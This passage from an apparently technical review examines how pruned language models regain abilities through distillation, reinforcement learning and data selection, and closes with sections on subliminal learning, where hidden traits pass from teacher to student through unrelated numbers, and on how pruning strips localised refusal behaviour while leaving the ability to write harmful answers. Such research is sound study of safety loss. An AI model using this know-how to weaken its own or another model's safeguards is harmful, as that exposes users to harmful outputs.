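The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model writing its own text. The runs had the same number of steps but not the same amount of computation, because the on-policy method also had to generate eight answers to each prompt. It also used a different measure of mismatch from the ordinary distillation run. Still, the 18-point gap is large, and similar gaps appeared in other settings. In Qwen3-8B with a quarter of its layers removed, on-policy distillation beat the best alternative by 11 points when the model answered directly and by 18 when it reasoned first.

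The method works poorly when the pruned model repeats itself. Early in training, between 55 and 75% of the pruned model's answers ended in loops. Once a passage has repeated several times, the unpruned model also predicts another repetition, so the two models agree and the loss provides almost no correction. The average mismatch between their predictions was 0.0014 on repeated tokens and 0.051 on ordinary ones, so a low loss at this stage is a sign of damage.

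ShortOPD, the version of on-policy distillation that Zhang and colleagues propose, lowers the maximum answer length from 2,048 tokens to 1,024 while loops are common and raises it again later. This reduced training time from 11.1 hours to 8.5. The final average was no higher than with a fixed limit, so varying the limit saves computation, but the recovery comes from the distillation itself.

### Reinforcement learning after pruning

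Reinforcement learning also trains the pruned model on its own answers, but it needs some correct answers to reward, and Zhang and colleagues' four-billion-weight model produced too few. After training on the same 29,585 mathematics and programming problems, that model scored 58.7% on GSM8K and 41.5% on HumanEval with on-policy distillation, but near zero with reinforcement learning.

At a success rate of 1.1% on GSM8K, eight attempts would include a correct one only about 9% of the time, even if all problems were equally hard:

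$$1-(1-0.011)^8 \approx 0.09$$

GRPO, one of the two versions of reinforcement learning in the experiment, compares the eight attempts with one another, so it gets no training signal when all of them fail.

Rewards become useful once other training has raised the success rate. Shrestha and colleagues added reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on self-generated answers. Qwen's retention on GSM8K rose from 33% to 42%, and Mistral's accuracy rose from 18% to 28.5%, although it fell sharply when training continued much beyond 1,500 steps. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain in *Gradually Compacting Large Language Models for Reasoning Like a Boiling Frog*. After they reduced Qwen2.5-7B to five billion weights and trained it on worked mathematics problems, it scored 70.9% on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to 86.9%, just above the unpruned model's 85.7%.

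### More training, and which weights to train

Mathematics comes back slowly. Dhoka and colleagues divided the recovery data equally among six kinds of task and compared a run of 1 million tokens with one of 4.48 million. The figures below are retention on GSM8K, averaged over three runs for the two trained models:

| Model | Layers removed | Before training | 1M tokens | 4.48M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
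| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

All four models were still improving, but SmolLM2's retention on tool use fell from 0.93 to 0.77 over the same stretch of training.

Short training runs were poor predictors of how much ability would eventually return. Dhoka and colleagues fitted curves to trial runs of at most 300,000 tokens and used them to plan how much data each ability should get. The curves forecast that mathematics retention would rise by no more than 0.10 in Qwen and 0.04 in SmolLM2, well below what longer runs achieved. For Llama, they forecast full recovery at 4.48 million tokens, but actual retention was 0.58. The trial runs used 3.48 million tokens per model in total. Using those tokens for longer training instead, with the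 data divided equally among the abilities, worked at least as well as any of the plans.

Zhang and colleagues found continued gains at a larger scale. A second pass over the prompts raised their on-policy model's average score from 48.46 to 53.45, and a third raised it to 55.41. MATH-500 rose from 42.0 to 50.6 and then 55.2, while open question answering hardly changed after the second pass. The third pass raised the average less than the second did, but mathematics was still improving.

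The choice of weights to train mattered about as much as the amount of data. Dhoka and colleagues compared adapters in every layer with full training of only the last three layers, using the same million tokens. Capped average retention was almost the same for Llama under both methods, but for the other three models it was 0.05 to 0.18 lower when only the last layers were trained. In Qwen, training only those layers left the weakest ability at a retention of 0.06. Adapters in every layer can correct the hidden state close to each gap, which may be why they usually did better.

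Training more weights doesn't always help, though. In *Train Overcomplete, Deploy Compact*, Oh, Lee and Ryu (2026) enlarged the adapters in a three-billion-weight Llama model from 16.5 million trainable weights to 650 million. After losing a quarter of its weights, the model retained 79.4% on multiple-choice tests with the larger adapters and 84.7% with the smaller ones. On written tests the two were nearly equal, at 34.3% and 35.0%.

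### Repairing one piece at a time

Wagner and colleagues tested local reconstruction on models after setting half the weights to zero. They matched one layer at a time to the unpruned model, using the hidden states from the pruned layers before it as that layer's input.

On LLaMA-3-8B, this took 2,048 text samples and 1.4 hours. Training the whole model with adapters took 131,072 samples and 19 hours, and the results were practically the same:

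| LLaMA-3-8B, half the weights removed | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.14 | 56.6% |
| Local reconstruction | 7.68 | 58.2% |
| Adapters in the whole model | 7.70 | 58.1% |

Reconstructing up to a quarter of the model together brought no further improvement. Reconstructing each weight matrix separately usually did worse, except in the largest models. Errors in one matrix can cancel errors in another, but only when training adjusts the matrices together.

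Local reconstruction thus achieves what adapters would while using few resources, but it doesn't close the gap to the unpruned LLaMA-3-8B, which has a perplexity of 5.83. The accuracy figure averages tests in which the model mostly picks from given answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the repaired models write solutions.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Pruned Large Language Models via Lost Component Compensation*, make an even smaller repair. They compare the outputs of attention heads before and after pruning, split the difference into components, and learn how much of each to add back. In LLaMA-7B with half its weights removed, restoring the largest components improved answers to yes-or-no questions more than adapters did. But the method shifts each head's output by the same amount for every input, so it can't replace a calculation that depends on the text.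 When Oh and colleagues applied it to their three-billion-weight Llama, which had lost entire layers, the model retained 80.5% on multiple-choice tests, four points less than with ordinary adapters.

Oh and colleagues' own method, OverRep, gives the repaired part extra capacity that exists only during training. They remove a run of late layers and train two of the remaining ones to turn the hidden state from before the gap into the one that used to leave it. While training lasts, each full matrix $P$ in the repaired part can have two companions, $W$ and $D$:

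$$\text{output} = D\,\mathcal{A}_s\big((P+W)x\big), \qquad \mathcal{A}_s(z) = \alpha_s\,\sigma(z) + (1-\alpha_s)\,z$$

Here $x$ is the input and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function the model already uses. The factor $\alpha_s$ starts at zero, rises early in training and returns to zero before the end. The expression then contains only matrix multiplications, so the three matrices collapse into one:

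$$\hat P = D(P+W)$$

The finished model has the same size and shape it would have had without the companions. Oh and colleagues tested the method with two losses. The retention figures are for the three-billion-parameter Llama with a quarter of its parameters removed. The written tests are GSM8K and two question-answering benchmarks.

| Recovery method | Multiple-choice tests | Written tests | GPU-hours |
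|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 84.7% | 35.0% | 8.9 |
| Full fine-tuning of the remaining layers | 85.9% | 48.2% | 12.1 |
| Distillation | 87.1% | 58.1% | 36.4 |
| OverRep, matching hidden states | 90.2% | 47.1% | 4.6 |
| OverRep with distillation | 91.8% | 61.0% | 7.0 |

The extra capacity improved on ordinary distillation by 4.7 points on multiple choice and 2.9 on the written tests, in a fifth of the time. The choice of training loss had a much larger effect on writing, where switching OverRep from matching hidden states to distillation added 14 points. This suggests that matching hidden states closely doesn't ensure good text. With half the parameters removed, even the best combination retained only 26.7% on the written tests.

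### Choosing what to remove

What survives pruning also affects how much training can restore. Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this time narrowing the layers instead of removing them. This cut 29.5% of the weights, more than deleting nine layers had, but did less damage. The model averaged 17.2 before recovery training, 43.7 after ordinary distillation and 51.5 after on-policy distillation. A mixed version, which lost three layers and some width, reached 55.2. On-policy distillation led by 8 or 9 points here, about half its lead after layer removal. Training on fixed text seems to work better when the pruned model can still write fairly coherently.

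Even among networks of identical size, recovery can depend mostly on which channels are removed. In *RECAL*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of Qwen3-8B's weights by narrowing its feed-forward layers. They chose the channels in five ways and gave each pruned model the same recovery training, first on the unpruned model's answers and then with on-policy distillation. They tested the models on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, where the unpruned model scored 61.4%.

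| Rule for choosing channels | AIME after pruning | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Pruner | 0.1% | 12.4% |
| Minitron | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| FLAP | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Wanda | 2.2% | 41.7% |
| Wanda with ReCal | 25.7% | 48.5% |

ReCal first prunes a trial copy of the model and finds the tokens where its predictions differ most from the unpruned model's. It then rescores the channels with more weight on those tokens and uses the new scores to prune the original. The method takes advantage of the fact that pruning affects some tokens much more than others. In Qwen3-8B, a fifth of the tokens accounted for about 82% of the mismatch. After full recovery training of the Wanda-pruned model, the same tokens still accounted for 69% of the remaining mismatch.

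The comparison is confounded because ReCal scores channels on complete worked answers, while the other rules used only prompts. ReCal also lowered instruction-following scores in all eight pairs of models that Jiang and colleagues tested, so it may protect reasoning but weaken other behaviour.

Wagner and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about how much the pruning rule matters. Before reconstruction, Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 41.2% when they removed its smallest weights and 59.2% when they used Wanda. After reconstruction, it scored 61.5% with either rule. The two results are compatible. Wagner and colleagues removed scattered weights, which leaves every channel partly intact, and mostly used multiple-choice tests. Jiang and colleagues deleted whole channels and tested long solutions, where small differences between models can accumulate.

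Removing weights gradually can also help. Zhao and colleagues shrank Gemma2-9B to about five billion weights by repeatedly removing a few parts and training briefly after each cut. As a control, they made all the cuts at once and then trained on the same data for the same 20 hours. The gradually pruned model scored 70.6% on GSM8K and 26.2% on MATH-500, compared with 58.7% and 18.2% for the control. The unpruned model scored 70.0% and 26.9%.

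These results show how much mathematical skill the smaller network can hold, but not that the old skill returned. The pruned model regained nearly all of its score at about 60% of the original size, but Zhao and colleagues trained it on 1.25 million mathematics problems and didn't give the unpruned model the same training. On Minerva Math, another mathematics test, their pruned Llama3-8B even beat the original, by 18.5% to 16.0%, so it had evidently learned something new.

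### A limit of size or of training?

Size alone doesn't explain the remaining gap, because networks of the same size can end up with very different scores. Jiang and colleagues' equally large models ranged from 12% to 48.5% on AIME, and Zhao and colleagues gained 12 points on GSM8K by pruning gradually. OverRep is perhaps the clearest case, since ordinary fine-tuning could in principle set the same matrices to the same final values.

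After Zhang and colleagues narrowed Qwen3-8B to 6.5 billion weights and trained it on-policy, it scored 78.9% on GSM8K and 50.6% on MATH-500. The unpruned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has the same number of layers and about two thirds as many weights as the narrowed model, scored 88.0% and 87.0%. The narrowed model is therefore large enough for this level of mathematics but hasn't had enough training to reach it.

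Minitron, which has 16 layers left after pruning, solved 23.9% of the GSM8K problems in Shrestha and colleagues' tests. OLMo-2-1B also has 16 layers, with far fewer weights, yet it solved 62% in Dhoka and colleagues' tests. The prompts and test sizes differed, and the two models were trained very differently, but 16 layers are evidently enough for much better school mathematics than Minitron's checkpoint could do.

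Heavier pruning makes recovery harder. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, removing more weights led to worse results after fine-tuning under every pruning rule. With ReCal, Qwen3-8B scored about 46% on AIME after fine-tuning when it had lost a quarter of its weights, but 27% when it had lost 35%. These results don't show why, because a deeper cut both leaves the model less capacity and destroys more of what it had learned, and either would lower the score at a fixed training budget.

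After a cut of about a quarter, recovery in mathematics and programming therefore seems to depend mainly on training and the pruning method. Most of these experiments used a tiny amount of training compared with pretraining, and several of the longer runs were still improving when they stopped. Qwen3-4B is good at mathematics despite being smaller than Qwen3-8B, but it doesn't know all the same facts or make the same mistakes. A pruned model may well have enough capacity for each skill that a benchmark measures but too little to reproduce the original's behaviour as a whole.

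## Does recovery reach beyond the data used for it?

Most gains in recovery experiments appear on tests that resemble the recovery data, such as school mathematics after training on school mathematics. To be restored, the pruned model must also behave like the original on other inputs, where the same training can help, have no effect or do harm.

### A worked illustration with two weights

A made-up network with two weights shows how recovery training can do harm. The original network adds its two inputs, $y = x_1 + x_2$, so both weights are 1. Pruning removes the weight on $x_2$ and leaves $y = x_1$. In the recovery data, the two inputs are equal in every example. If both are $a$, the right answer is $2a$, so training raises the remaining weight to 2.

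| Input | Original | Pruned | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The recovered network is perfect again on any test that resembles the recovery data. At (1, −1), however, training raises the error from 1 to 2. At (1, 0), where pruning had done no damage, the recovered network is wrong by 1. In general, the error is $|x_2|$ after pruning and $|x_1 - x_2|$ after recovery. Training therefore helps when the two inputs differ by less than $|x_2|$ and hurts when they differ by more.

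Longer training would not help, because 2 is already the best weight for this data. More varied data would not restore the original network either. If the two inputs were unrelated and averaged zero, the best value for the remaining weight would be 1, and training would leave the pruned network unchanged. One weight can't reproduce the original network's output on every input, so the choice of data only affects which inputs the pruned network gets wrong.

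### Common, rare and absent directions

Recovery can also be incomplete in a network that has enough capacity, as a second invented case shows. Take a linear network and compare its weights with the original's. Split the difference into separate directions, and let $L$ be the average squared size of the recovery inputs along a direction. A direction that appears at strength 1 in every example has $L = 1$, one that appears in one example in 100 has $L = 0.01$, and one that never appears has $L = 0$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error $e$ along a direction after $t$ steps is

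$$e_t = (1 - 0.1L)^t\, e_0, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i L_i e_i^2$$

Suppose that there is one direction of each kind and that all three start with the same error:

| Direction | $L$ | Share of the starting loss | Error left after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every example | 1 | 99% | practically none |
| In one example in 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 61% |
| In no example | 0 | 0% | 100% |

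The measured loss has fallen by 99.6%, but an input that depends on the rare direction still has most of its original error, and one that depends on the absent direction still has all of it. The error in the common direction falls by 99% in 44 steps. The same reduction takes about 4,600 steps in the rare direction, and the error in the absent direction never falls.

Real networks are less rigid, because the same weights serve many inputs. When training takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the loss $\ell$ on input $x$, the output on another input $z$ changes by about

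$$\Delta f(z) \approx -\eta\,\big(\nabla f(z)\cdot\nabla f(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f(x)}$$

where $\nabla f$ lists how strongly each weight affects the output. If $x$ and $z$ use the same weights in similar ways, a correction for one carries over to the other. Suppose that deleting some layers leaves every hidden state too small. Training on English text could then correct the scale, and Portuguese would improve as well.

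Because inputs share weights, training on one input can also make the output for another worse. In the two-weight network, the surviving weight affects the outputs at (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally, but the first output was too low and the second too high, so the correction that repaired one made the other worse. Retraining on one kind of input should therefore help another when pruning has damaged the outputs for both in the same way, but not when the damage is specific to one of them.

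### Removing one subject from the recovery data

Zhang and colleagues tested how missing training data affects the recovery of Qwen3-4B-Instruct after nine of its 36 layers are removed. They trained four copies of the pruned model by on-policy distillation from the original model. One run used mathematics, programming and general prompts, and each of the others replaced one of these three types with more prompts from the other two. To keep the runs comparable, all four used the same number of prompts and 710 training steps.

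| Test | Pruned | All prompts | No mathematics | No programming | No general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.14 | 62.70 | 8.04 | 58.45 | 54.21 |
| MATH-500 | 1.60 | 42.00 | 6.00 | 33.40 | 28.80 |
| HumanEval | 0.00 | 43.90 | 28.66 | 0.61 | 48.17 |
| MBPP | 0.00 | 49.81 | 43.19 | 2.33 | 50.19 |
| Alpaca, graded 1–10 | 1.14 | 4.68 | 3.96 | 4.47 | 3.01 |
| Summaries, graded 1–10 | 1.06 | 7.94 | 7.19 | 7.88 | 5.41 |

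Alpaca here is a set of everyday instructions. The share of a recovery gain that survives without the relevant prompts is

$$\frac{\text{score without the subject} - \text{pruned score}}{\text{score with all prompts} - \text{pruned score}}$$

The ratio is $6.90/61.56$, or 11%, for GSM8K, $0.61/43.90$, or 1.4%, for HumanEval, and $1.87/3.54$, or 53%, for Alpaca. The model whose recovery data had no programming prompts solved one of HumanEval's 164 problems, compared with 72 for the model whose data included them.

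All-or-nothing marking exaggerates the contrast. If a program depends on 100 choices, raising the accuracy of each from 95% to 99.2% raises the share of working programs from under 1% to about 45%. The model trained without programming prompts may therefore have regained much of its skill at predicting single tokens of code and still be useless for writing programs. GPT-5.5 gives partial credit when grading replies, which may be one reason more of the Alpaca gain survived. General prompts are also harder to remove completely, because a model that explains a mathematics problem is still following a request in English.

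A separate run supports the Alpaca result. Zhang and colleagues also trained this pruned model using only mathematics and programming prompts from a different collection, for their comparison with reinforcement learning. It scored 2.81 on Alpaca and 5.39 on summaries, close to the 3.01 and 5.41 in the table.

Training on each subject helped with the other. Removing the mathematics prompts cut the number of HumanEval problems solved from 72 to 47, even though the model was trained on more programming prompts than before. Removing the programming prompts lowered the MATH-500 score by almost nine points. Both subjects require long, exact, step-by-step answers, so pruning probably damaged both in some of the same ways. Zhang and colleagues report one run per mixture, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the losses on the subjects left out are far too large to be explained by chance.

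### Knowledge that returned without being taught

The results differ on multiple-choice tests. Zhang and colleagues tested the recovered models on four that were not part of the recovery data: ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, MMLU and WinoGrande. Guessing would score about 31% on average across the four.

| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Average score | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned | 45.7% | 32% |
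| After on-policy distillation | 67.6% | 80% |
| After fine-tuning on the dataset's answers | 74.9% | 96% |
| Unpruned | 76.7% | 100% |

Fine-tuning raised the score on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, from 41.7% to 69.1%. The unpruned model scored 70.9%. About 45,000 training examples on mathematics, programming and general requests are very unlikely to have retaught the model all the facts that MMLU tests. Most of those facts must have stayed in the surviving weights, and training made them usable. Even the model trained only on mathematics and programming prompts averaged 61.6% on the four tests, compared with 41.3% and 48.2% for two versions that had learned almost nothing from reinforcement learning.

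The recovery did not spread to writing. The same fine-tuned model that had almost fully recovered on multiple choice averaged only 21 on the eight written tests.

Dhoka and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller models. Five of the six abilities they tested had matching training examples, but knowledge had only general instructions. After a million tokens of recovery training, chance-corrected retention on MMLU rose from 0.68 to about 0.9 in SmolLM2 and from 0.09 to about 0.4 in OLMo. The OLMo figure is rough because the unpruned model scored only 11 points above guessing.

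Training on another 3.48 million tokens did not improve knowledge further in any of the four models, while mathematics, which had its own examples, kept improving in all of them. One explanation is that training soon repairs the damage that knowledge shares with other abilities, and the general instructions contain little about the facts that are still missing.

### Instruction data or the test's own subject

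If much of the damage is general, broad instruction data might repair a specific skill as well as examples of that skill would. Salim and colleagues compared the two by pruning a Llama model and then training it on 1.5 million tokens of general instructions, the same amount of GSM8K training problems, or both. The general instructions came from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 requests with answers.

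Averaged over all pruning settings, recovery raised the overall score by 1.0 point with general instructions, 0.5 with GSM8K problems alone and 0.9 with a mixture. General instructions also worked slightly better on GSM8K itself. In one setting, pruning lowered the model's GSM8K score from 72.3% to 55.6%. Recovery raised it to 58.1% with GSM8K problems and 60.0% with general instructions.

Salim and colleagues' explanation is that pruned models often fail because they don't respond coherently, and that training on any instructions can repair this. Such damage would be shared across tasks, so the result is plausible. But the 1.9-point difference is small, about 25 of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, and the researchers ran each training only once.

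Recovery training did not repair severe damage to the model's mathematical ability, whether it used GSM8K problems or general instructions. With passages from books as the calibration text, the pruned model scored only 18.7% on GSM8K. Recovery training lowered this score slightly, to 15.6% with GSM8K problems and 16.8% with general instructions.

These results are consistent with those of Zhang and colleagues, because the amounts of training were so different. Their pruned model generated about 250 million tokens during its recovery, and its GSM8K score rose by more than 60 points. Because that model had so much more to regain, leaving a subject out of the training data had a far larger effect. Together, the two experiments suggest that general instructions can repair how a model responds, but that rebuilding a badly damaged skill takes examples of that skill.

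Shrestha and colleagues' pruned Llama did better on GSM8K after training on a broad instruction collection than after training on GSM8K's own problems, so the examples need not come from the test itself.

### Recovery on encyclopedia text

Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, used recovery data that was unlike most of their tests. They pruned ten models by between 10% and 90% and fitted a curve to the results:

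$$\text{score} = \text{unpruned score} \times P_0\,(1-r)^{\alpha}$$

Here $r$ is the share of the model removed and $P_0$ is a correction for the starting level. A larger $\alpha$ means the score falls faster. The researchers used rank-8 adapters to train the pruned models on 1,000 samples of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then fitted the curve again. The last two columns apply their fitted values to a model pruned to half its size.

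| Tests | $\alpha$ before recovery | $\alpha$ after recovery | Retention before | Retention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language prediction | 0.73 | 0.47 | 46% | 62% |
| Answering questions | 2.42 | 2.39 | 27% | 25% |
| Reasoning | 0.22 | 0.24 | 82% | 76% |

Only language prediction improved. The small declines in the other two rows are within the usual error of the fits, so they may not be real. Half of the language group is WikiText itself, and the other half is LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story passage. Sengupta and colleagues don't report separate results for the two after recovery, so part of the improvement may be limited to the recovery data.

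They conclude that fine-tuning restores general patterns of language but has limited success restoring knowledge retrieval. Their question-answering test, CoQA, doesn't support the second claim very well. It provides the passage that contains the answer, so it depends more on reading and writing than on stored facts.

Guessing partly explains the high retention for reasoning. All five reasoning tests are multiple choice, and guessing would average 35%, more than half of what an unpruned LLaMA-7B scores. The recovery training was also very brief, and Sengupta and colleagues present this part of their work as an illustration, not a theory of recovery. Still, their results show that a pruned model can get better at predicting ordinary text while its written answers remain as poor as before.

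### Choosing data by damage

If recovery spread easily to every ability, it would hardly matter which examples a developer used. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *PASER*, start from the opposite assumption. Their method groups instructions by meaning and measures how far the pruned model's predictions differ from the unpruned model's in each group. It then divides the training budget in proportion:

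$$n_k = B \cdot \frac{d_k}{\sum_j d_j}$$

where $B$ is the total number of examples, $d_k$ is the average difference in group $k$ and $n_k$ is the number of examples that the group receives. With a budget of 10,000 and two groups whose differences are 0.3 and 0.1, the first group gets 7,500 examples and the second gets 2,500. Within each group, the method prefers examples with a large difference and a low training cost, and it drops examples whose concepts seem to conflict with those already chosen.

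He and colleagues compared this selection with using all of Alpaca or a random part of it. The table gives LLaMA2-7B's average on seven tests, where the unpruned model scored 62.9%:

| Pruning method | No training | All of Alpaca | Random part | PASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Pruner, 25% | 57.8% | 35.6% | 47.7% | 61.1% |
| SliceGPT, 25% | 54.3% | 57.2% | 55.5% | 64.3% |
| Wanda, half the weights | 54.4% | 58.7% | 56.6% | 62.0% |
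| SparseGPT, half the weights | 59.9% | 58.8% | 57.6% | 62.8% |

PASER did best with every pruning method. The 64.3% score is higher than the unpruned model's, so part of that gain is new skill rather than restoration.

In the first row, training on all of Alpaca lowered the average by 22 points. He and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant and conflicting instructions and to the pruned model's reduced capacity. But guessing would average 35.7% on these tests, so the training left the model with no measurable skill, and its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 20 to 736. The same dataset helped two of the other three pruned models. Unstable training, for example from an unsuitable learning rate, is a more likely explanation for such a complete collapse.

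Taking more training examples from the more damaged groups accounted for only a small part of PASER's advantage. When He and colleagues instead drew the same number at random from every group, average scores fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points. With LLM-Pruner, this simpler version still scored 60.3%, compared with 47.7% for training on a random subset of Alpaca.

Dhoka and colleagues tested the principle in small models by dividing a million tokens according to how far each ability had fallen. Retention in mathematics was 0.05 higher than with an equal division in Llama and 0.10 higher in OLMo, but slightly lower in Qwen and SmolLM2. Zhang and colleagues found that leaving a subject out entirely does great damage. Once every subject is included, small changes to the proportions seem to matter much less.

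### Abilities that return and then decline

Dhoka and colleagues' recovery data closely matched their tests in instruction following as well as mathematics. For instruction following, they added checkable rules to ordinary requests, much as IFEval does. They warn that their results may therefore overstate recovery on other tasks that need the same abilities. For example, a model that has learned to follow ten kinds of rule may still fail to follow an eleventh.

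Even closely matched data didn't prevent losses during recovery training. The unpruned SmolLM2 made the right function call, the kind of request that lets a model use outside software, on 69% of the test prompts. Retention then changed as follows:

| SmolLM2, function calling | Retention | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| After pruning | 0.05 | 3% |
| After 1 million tokens | 0.93 | 64% |
| After 4.48 million tokens | 0.77 | 53% |

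Function calling had already recovered before it declined again, so pruning can't be the direct cause of the second loss. A lack of examples can't be the cause either, because function calls made up a sixth of the training tokens throughout. Training on the five other kinds of task may have changed weights that function calling uses, or the model may have overfitted to examples it saw more than once.

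Function calling declined in SmolLM2, but over the same stretch it held steady in Llama and OLMo and improved in Qwen. The decline is one of the largest among 24 combinations of model and ability, so chance may have exaggerated it. Still, it shows why testing only at the end of training isn't enough to tell what pruning destroyed. A developer who had tested SmolLM2 only after 4.48 million tokens would have concluded that pruning had removed a quarter of this skill.

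Recovery training can also raise a model's score on one test while lowering it on a similar one. After He et al. trained the SparseGPT-pruned model on all of Alpaca, its score fell from 69.1% to 63.7% on the easier ARC science questions but rose from 36.9% to 39.6% on the harder ones.

### Subliminal learning

Distillation from the unpruned model might carry over abilities that the recovery prompts don't cover. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described an effect of this kind, which they called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything else and train a student model on the rest. After this training, the student sometimes names cats as its favourite animal much more often than before.

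Most of this research concerns such preferences, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that capabilities can pass from teacher to student in the same way. An unpruned model's answers to programming prompts might therefore also pass on some of its mathematical ability to a pruned model trained on them.

The original explanation requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that both need the same internal structures so that the student can link a shift in the numbers to the preference that caused it. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models, which do not share a starting point. A Qwen student named tigers in 8.4% of its answers before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers, and in 2.6% afterward.

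A pruned copy seems to meet this condition unusually well, because each of its surviving weights has exactly the teacher's value. The mathematics is less encouraging. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises the theory: imitating the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher. Let the student start at $\theta_0$ and the teacher be at $\theta_0 + \Delta$, and let $J$ record how the outputs on the training text respond to each weight. If $\Delta$ is small, one training step moves the student along $J^\top J\Delta$, and

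$$\Delta \cdot J^\top J \Delta = |J\Delta|^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the text is about.

In a pruned copy, however, $\Delta$ consists entirely of the deleted weights, which training can't change. The surviving weights already match the teacher's, so no training step can bring them closer, and the guarantee no longer applies. $\Delta$ is also not small when a quarter of the layers are missing.

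In the two-weight network, for example, the surviving weight started at its original value of 1. Training it to imitate the original network moved it to 2 and doubled the error at (1, −1). If the deleted weight had been free to grow back, training would have added 0.5 to each weight, giving 1.5 and 0.5. These are closer to the original weights overall, and the error at (1, −1) would have stayed at 1.

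Researchers also disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of adapters. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student that had learned from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned them in 50% of its replies under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer without adapters, and even between models with different starting weights, sizes and architectures.

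Training runs that leave out a subject test more directly whether a pruned model's abilities recover beyond the training data. Even though Zhang and colleagues' pruned model learned from the original unpruned model, it regained little mathematical ability without mathematics prompts and almost no programming ability without programming prompts. Training on unrelated text may have restored some of the missing skill, but not enough to replace training on the subject itself.

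## What happens to refusal and other safety behaviour?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Most recovery data consists of mathematics problems, programs and everyday instructions, which don't train a pruned model to refuse. The model could therefore regain its test scores but still answer requests that the original would have refused.

Researchers also call safety behaviour "sparse", which can mean that it rarely appears in the data or that it depends on few of the model's weights.

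### Rare behaviour and localised behaviour

Damage to a rare behaviour, one that few training examples call for, hardly affects the average loss, so training repairs it slowly, as with the rare direction in the linear network. If the recovery data contain no harmful requests, training may not repair refusal at all.

Pruning can remove safety behaviour if that behaviour is localised, meaning that it depends on a small share of the weights. Calibration text usually contains nothing harmful, so a neuron that responds mainly to harmful requests gets a low importance score and is likely to be removed. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) suggests this as a reason why pruned models become less safe. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) offers a similar explanation for pruning by size, which removes small weights that safety training relies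 on. General scores hardly change in either case, because performance on general tests doesn't depend on the removed weights.

Some behaviours are rare without being localised, and others are localised without being rare. Portuguese is rare in English recovery data, but a model probably uses weights throughout the network to write it. Matching brackets is common in programs, yet it depended heavily on one layer of Qwen2.5-7B. What recovery training can do for refusal depends on both properties:

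| | Recovery data contain refusals | Recovery data contain none |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning spared the weights behind refusal | Refusal should return quickly | Refusal may survive, unless training wears it away |
| Pruning removed those weights | Other weights must learn to refuse | Refusal is likely to stay damaged |

Refusal seems to be localised in many models. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) cites several studies in which refusal depended on a small share of a model's neurons and could be removed with little effect on general abilities. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced refusal to a few neighbouring layers, while the ability to write harmful answers involved more of the network. Deleting layers could therefore remove much of a model's refusal but leave most of its ability to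 write harmful answers. In mixture-of-experts models, refusal can depend on a few experts. *SafeStart* (2026) reports that these models also become less safe when fewer experts are run per token to save time.

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found no evidence that refusal depends on particular components of a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. The researchers identified 30 components that seemed critical for refusal and pruned them by half. The model then gave a coherent refusal to 32.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 32.6% when they pruned randomly chosen components instead. These components are much larger than neurons, so refusal could still depend on a few neurons scattered across many of them.

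### Refusal in four small models

Dhoka and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on refusal before and after recovery training. They gave their four small models 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones from XSTest, a test whose harmless questions often sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The unpruned models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe prompts. After pruning removed between an eighth and a quarter of their layers, they refused 29% to 51%.

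These figures don't show how many harmful answers the pruned models gave. A program counted a reply as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of 27 stock phrases, and counted every other reply as compliance, even gibberish. It agreed with a human reader on 92% of 240 replies. But the pruned models often failed to produce usable output on other tests, so some of the replies counted as compliance may have been gibberish. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* avoids this problem by counting incoherent replies separately.

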